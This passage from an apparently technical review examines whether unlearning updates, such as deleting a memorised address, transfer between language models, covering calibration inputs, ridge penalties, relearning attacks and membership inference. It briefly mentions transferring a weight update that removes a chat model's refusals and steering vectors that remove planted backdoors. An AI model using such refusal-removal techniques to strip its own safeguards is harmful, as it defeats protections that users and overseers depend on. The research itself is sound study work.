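| 1.5B to 0.5B | Mathematics | 33.22 | 32.20 | 34.01 | 34.15 | – |

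For instruction following, ARIADNE came close to fine-tuning in both directions. For mathematics, it raised scores by only about one point, although fine-tuning had raised the source's score from 61.70% to 76.33%. Rinaldi and colleagues suggest that the smallest model lacks the capacity for the skill. That can't explain the result for the 3-billion-parameter model, which may have had little to gain because it already scored nearly as well as the fine-tuned source.

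Following instructions is a general habit that affects almost every answer, and the models may already have had much of the ability it draws on. Solving a mathematical problem depends more on getting several specific steps right. This difference matters for deletion because a memorised address is even more specific than those steps.

### Whether a deletion would transfer

No published study appears to have transferred an unlearning update between models with different architectures. The three papers mostly study the transfer of skills that a model acquired. Among their tests, the closest to a deletion is by Rinaldi and colleagues, who took a weight update that removes a chat model's refusals and transferred it between two sizes of Qwen2.5. ARIADNE carried over part of the change. But refusal is a general behaviour, so the result doesn't show that the removal of a single record would transfer.

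*Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* tests a more specific removal, that of a backdoor, which is a planted behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. It uses learned maps between activation spaces to transfer *steering vectors*, which a developer adds to a model's activations while it runs. Some of these vectors remove a backdoor. The paper covers models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

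A backdoor, like a memorised record, links a specific input to a specific output. But its trigger is designed to have a strong, consistent effect, so it should be easier to find in the activations than one person's address. A steering vector also leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who has the model can run it without the vector.

A simple experiment would come closer to a deletion. Ilharco and colleagues made image models forget a task by subtracting a weight difference. The THESEUS rule is linear, so negating a difference before transport gives the same result as negating it afterward. A researcher could therefore subtract the transported difference from the target and check whether the target forgets the task. None of the three papers includes this test. It would need a control, because a misaligned update could damage the target generally. For their control, Ilharco and colleagues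 used a random vector of the same size, which did not cause selective forgetting.

Even if the method works on deletions as well as it does on skills, the result may not be good enough, because part of a skill is useful but part of a deletion may not be. In the previous section's example, the descendant gave Leeds a probability of 80%, and a full deletion would lower this to one third. If 46% of the change in log-odds transferred, the descendant would still give Leeds a probability of 61%. The address would remain its most likely answer. (The 46% is ARIADNE's share of the accuracy gain from larger to smaller, used here only as an illustration.)

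The averages also hide large differences between tasks. When transferring an update from the larger vision model to the smaller one, ARIADNE raised accuracy on handwritten digits from 76.49% to 97.83%, close to the 99.73% from fine-tuning. In classifying 196 car models, accuracy stayed at 88.89%, whereas fine-tuning reached 93.24%. On 397 types of scene, ARIADNE gained 0.05 points out of a possible 8.54. It did best on tasks with few categories and worst on some of the tasks that required the finest distinctions, and telling one person's record from similar ones also requires a fine distinction.

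A developer could try to compensate for a partial transfer by multiplying the update by a larger number. In the skill experiments, Rinaldi and colleagues chose the multiplier that gave the best validation accuracy. Deletion has no such simple target, because too large a multiplier would make the true answer suspiciously unlikely, as with the output corrections in the previous section.

### Which calibration inputs a deletion needs

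In the skill experiments, the calibration images came from the task itself. The equivalent for a deletion would be to calibrate on the forget set. When Son and colleagues took all 100 calibration images from a single class, BiCo's accuracy fell from 76.54% to 66.02%.

ARIADNE has the clearest need for calibration data beyond the retained data. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that representation misdirection, for example, keeps activations on retained data consistent with the original model's. If a developer calibrated ARIADNE only on retained data, the displacement D would therefore be close to zero, and so would the update. The descendant would pass any test on retained data but still hold the deleted record.

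THESEUS and BiCo get the deletion from the base model's weight difference, so they need calibration inputs only to estimate the maps. Those inputs might not have to include the deleted record. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) describes transferring emotion vectors between models using a Procrustes map estimated from 3,000 neutral faces, with 3,000 generic images as a control. The map is estimated without the emotion vectors or their labels.

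But the map has to be accurate in the directions that the deletion changes. Tang and colleagues note that each gradient step changes a layer's weights only along that layer's inputs, so an unlearning update acts along the input directions of the forget and retain examples. If the calibration inputs don't cover some of the forget directions, they can't determine how the Procrustes map should translate them.

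Tang and colleagues' measurements suggest how much of this might be covered by retained data. For an image model that had to forget several kinds of tree, they measured how far the main forget directions lay within the 16 main retain directions, on a scale where 1 means completely. The average was 0.8 to 1.0 in the early layers but only 0.4 to 0.6 in the last group of layers, where their edits were most useful. A larger set of retained images would cover more directions than these 16, so the figures probably overstate the problem. They still suggest that retained data would be least informative in the layers that matter most.

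Text that resembles the record might be a reasonable substitute. If the record is an address, the developer could use invented sentences about other people and towns. Nobody has tested whether a map built from such sentences is accurate enough to transfer the deletion of a real address.

The inputs may also need to cover more than one language. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) unlearned information in one language and tested the model in others. The forgetting often carried over better between languages from the same family or with the same script. If deletion in the base model is uneven in this way, a developer who calibrates ARIADNE only on English text would measure the deletion's effect only in English.

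### How the ridge penalty treats a rare record

Including the record once in the calibration set may not be enough for ARIADNE, because its ridge penalty λ shrinks changes along directions where few calibration inputs have large activations. If the total squared activation along a direction of H is s, ridge regression reproduces a fraction s/(s + λ) of the desired change along that direction.

Suppose a record appears in one row of H, has average length, and points in a direction that no other row uses. Then s is about equal to λ, and the update produces only half of the desired change. If the record appears in *k* such rows, the fraction is *k*/(*k* + 1), so it would take nine rows to reach 90%. These fractions are calculated from the formula, not measured. The fraction would probably be lower for real text, because a record shares most of its activation with other sentences.

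The developer could reduce the penalty. Rinaldi and colleagues found similar average accuracy over a hundredfold range of smaller penalties, but the calculation became unstable with no penalty. They measured accuracy only on skills, where losing a rarely used direction hardly affects the average.

Those directions may be important for a deletion. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues, as its subtitle puts it, that "the minor components in representations matter", meaning the directions in which activations vary little. If so, an update that omits them might pass an ordinary test of the descendant's answers but still fail a relearning test.

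### What the descendant would copy from the base

A perfect transfer would still reproduce any faults in the base's deletion. *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) compared activations in original, unlearned and retrained image models. The unlearned models were not necessarily closer to the retrained model than the original was. The change recorded in the base may therefore be specific to one unlearning method, in which case copying it would not move the descendant towards its own retrained reference.

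Deletion may also fail in the base model, before any transfer. When Tang and colleagues tried to remove random sets of individual images, none of the methods they tested matched retraining. Two of them, including their own, had almost no effect. Two others made the deleted images stand out, so that a membership-inference attack was right 84–88% of the time, compared with 63–68% for the retrained model. Transferring an update from either of the first two methods would not remove the data from the descendant, and an update from the other two could expose whose data had been deleted.

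An unlearning method that works directly on activations might be easier to transfer. *Representation Unlearning* (2026) keeps the model's weights fixed and learns a small map that adjusts the activations in the second-to-last layer. If that map is a matrix M and the two models have equal widths, a Procrustes rotation T would turn it into TᵀMT for the descendant. This follows from the algebra, but the method was designed for a single model. The transferred map would also leave every earlier layer of the descendant unchanged.

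ARIADNE changes more of the network, but only one matrix in each block. The attention layers and the first feed-forward matrices keep whatever they learned from the forget set. Lee and colleagues found that a model could match a clean one's outputs almost perfectly and still relearn quickly, and there is no reason to expect a transferred update to do better. For an upcycled descendant, the developer would also have to fit a separate update for each expert, which none of the papers attempts.

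Several deletions could be harder to transfer together than one alone. Rinaldi and colleagues combined all eight image skills in the source, then transferred the result to the smaller model. ARIADNE gained 1.25 or 4.67 points, depending on how they combined the skills, compared with an average of 12.00 when each skill had its own update. Transferring the skills separately and combining them in the target gained 5.40 to 5.68 points. Much of the loss therefore comes from combining the skills, whether before or after transfer. A developer who handles erasure requests in batches might face similar interference.

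Transfer also saves less computation for deletions than for skills. Son and colleagues compare one pass over a calibration set with 2,000 steps of fine-tuning, but unlearning can be much shorter, and Lee and colleagues unlearned their language model in as few as 100 steps. If the developer needs the forget data for calibration anyway, running those steps directly on the descendant may take little extra effort. Transfer would then be worthwhile mainly if it avoided the search for a suitable learning rate on each descendant, though the developer would have to choose a multiplier instead.
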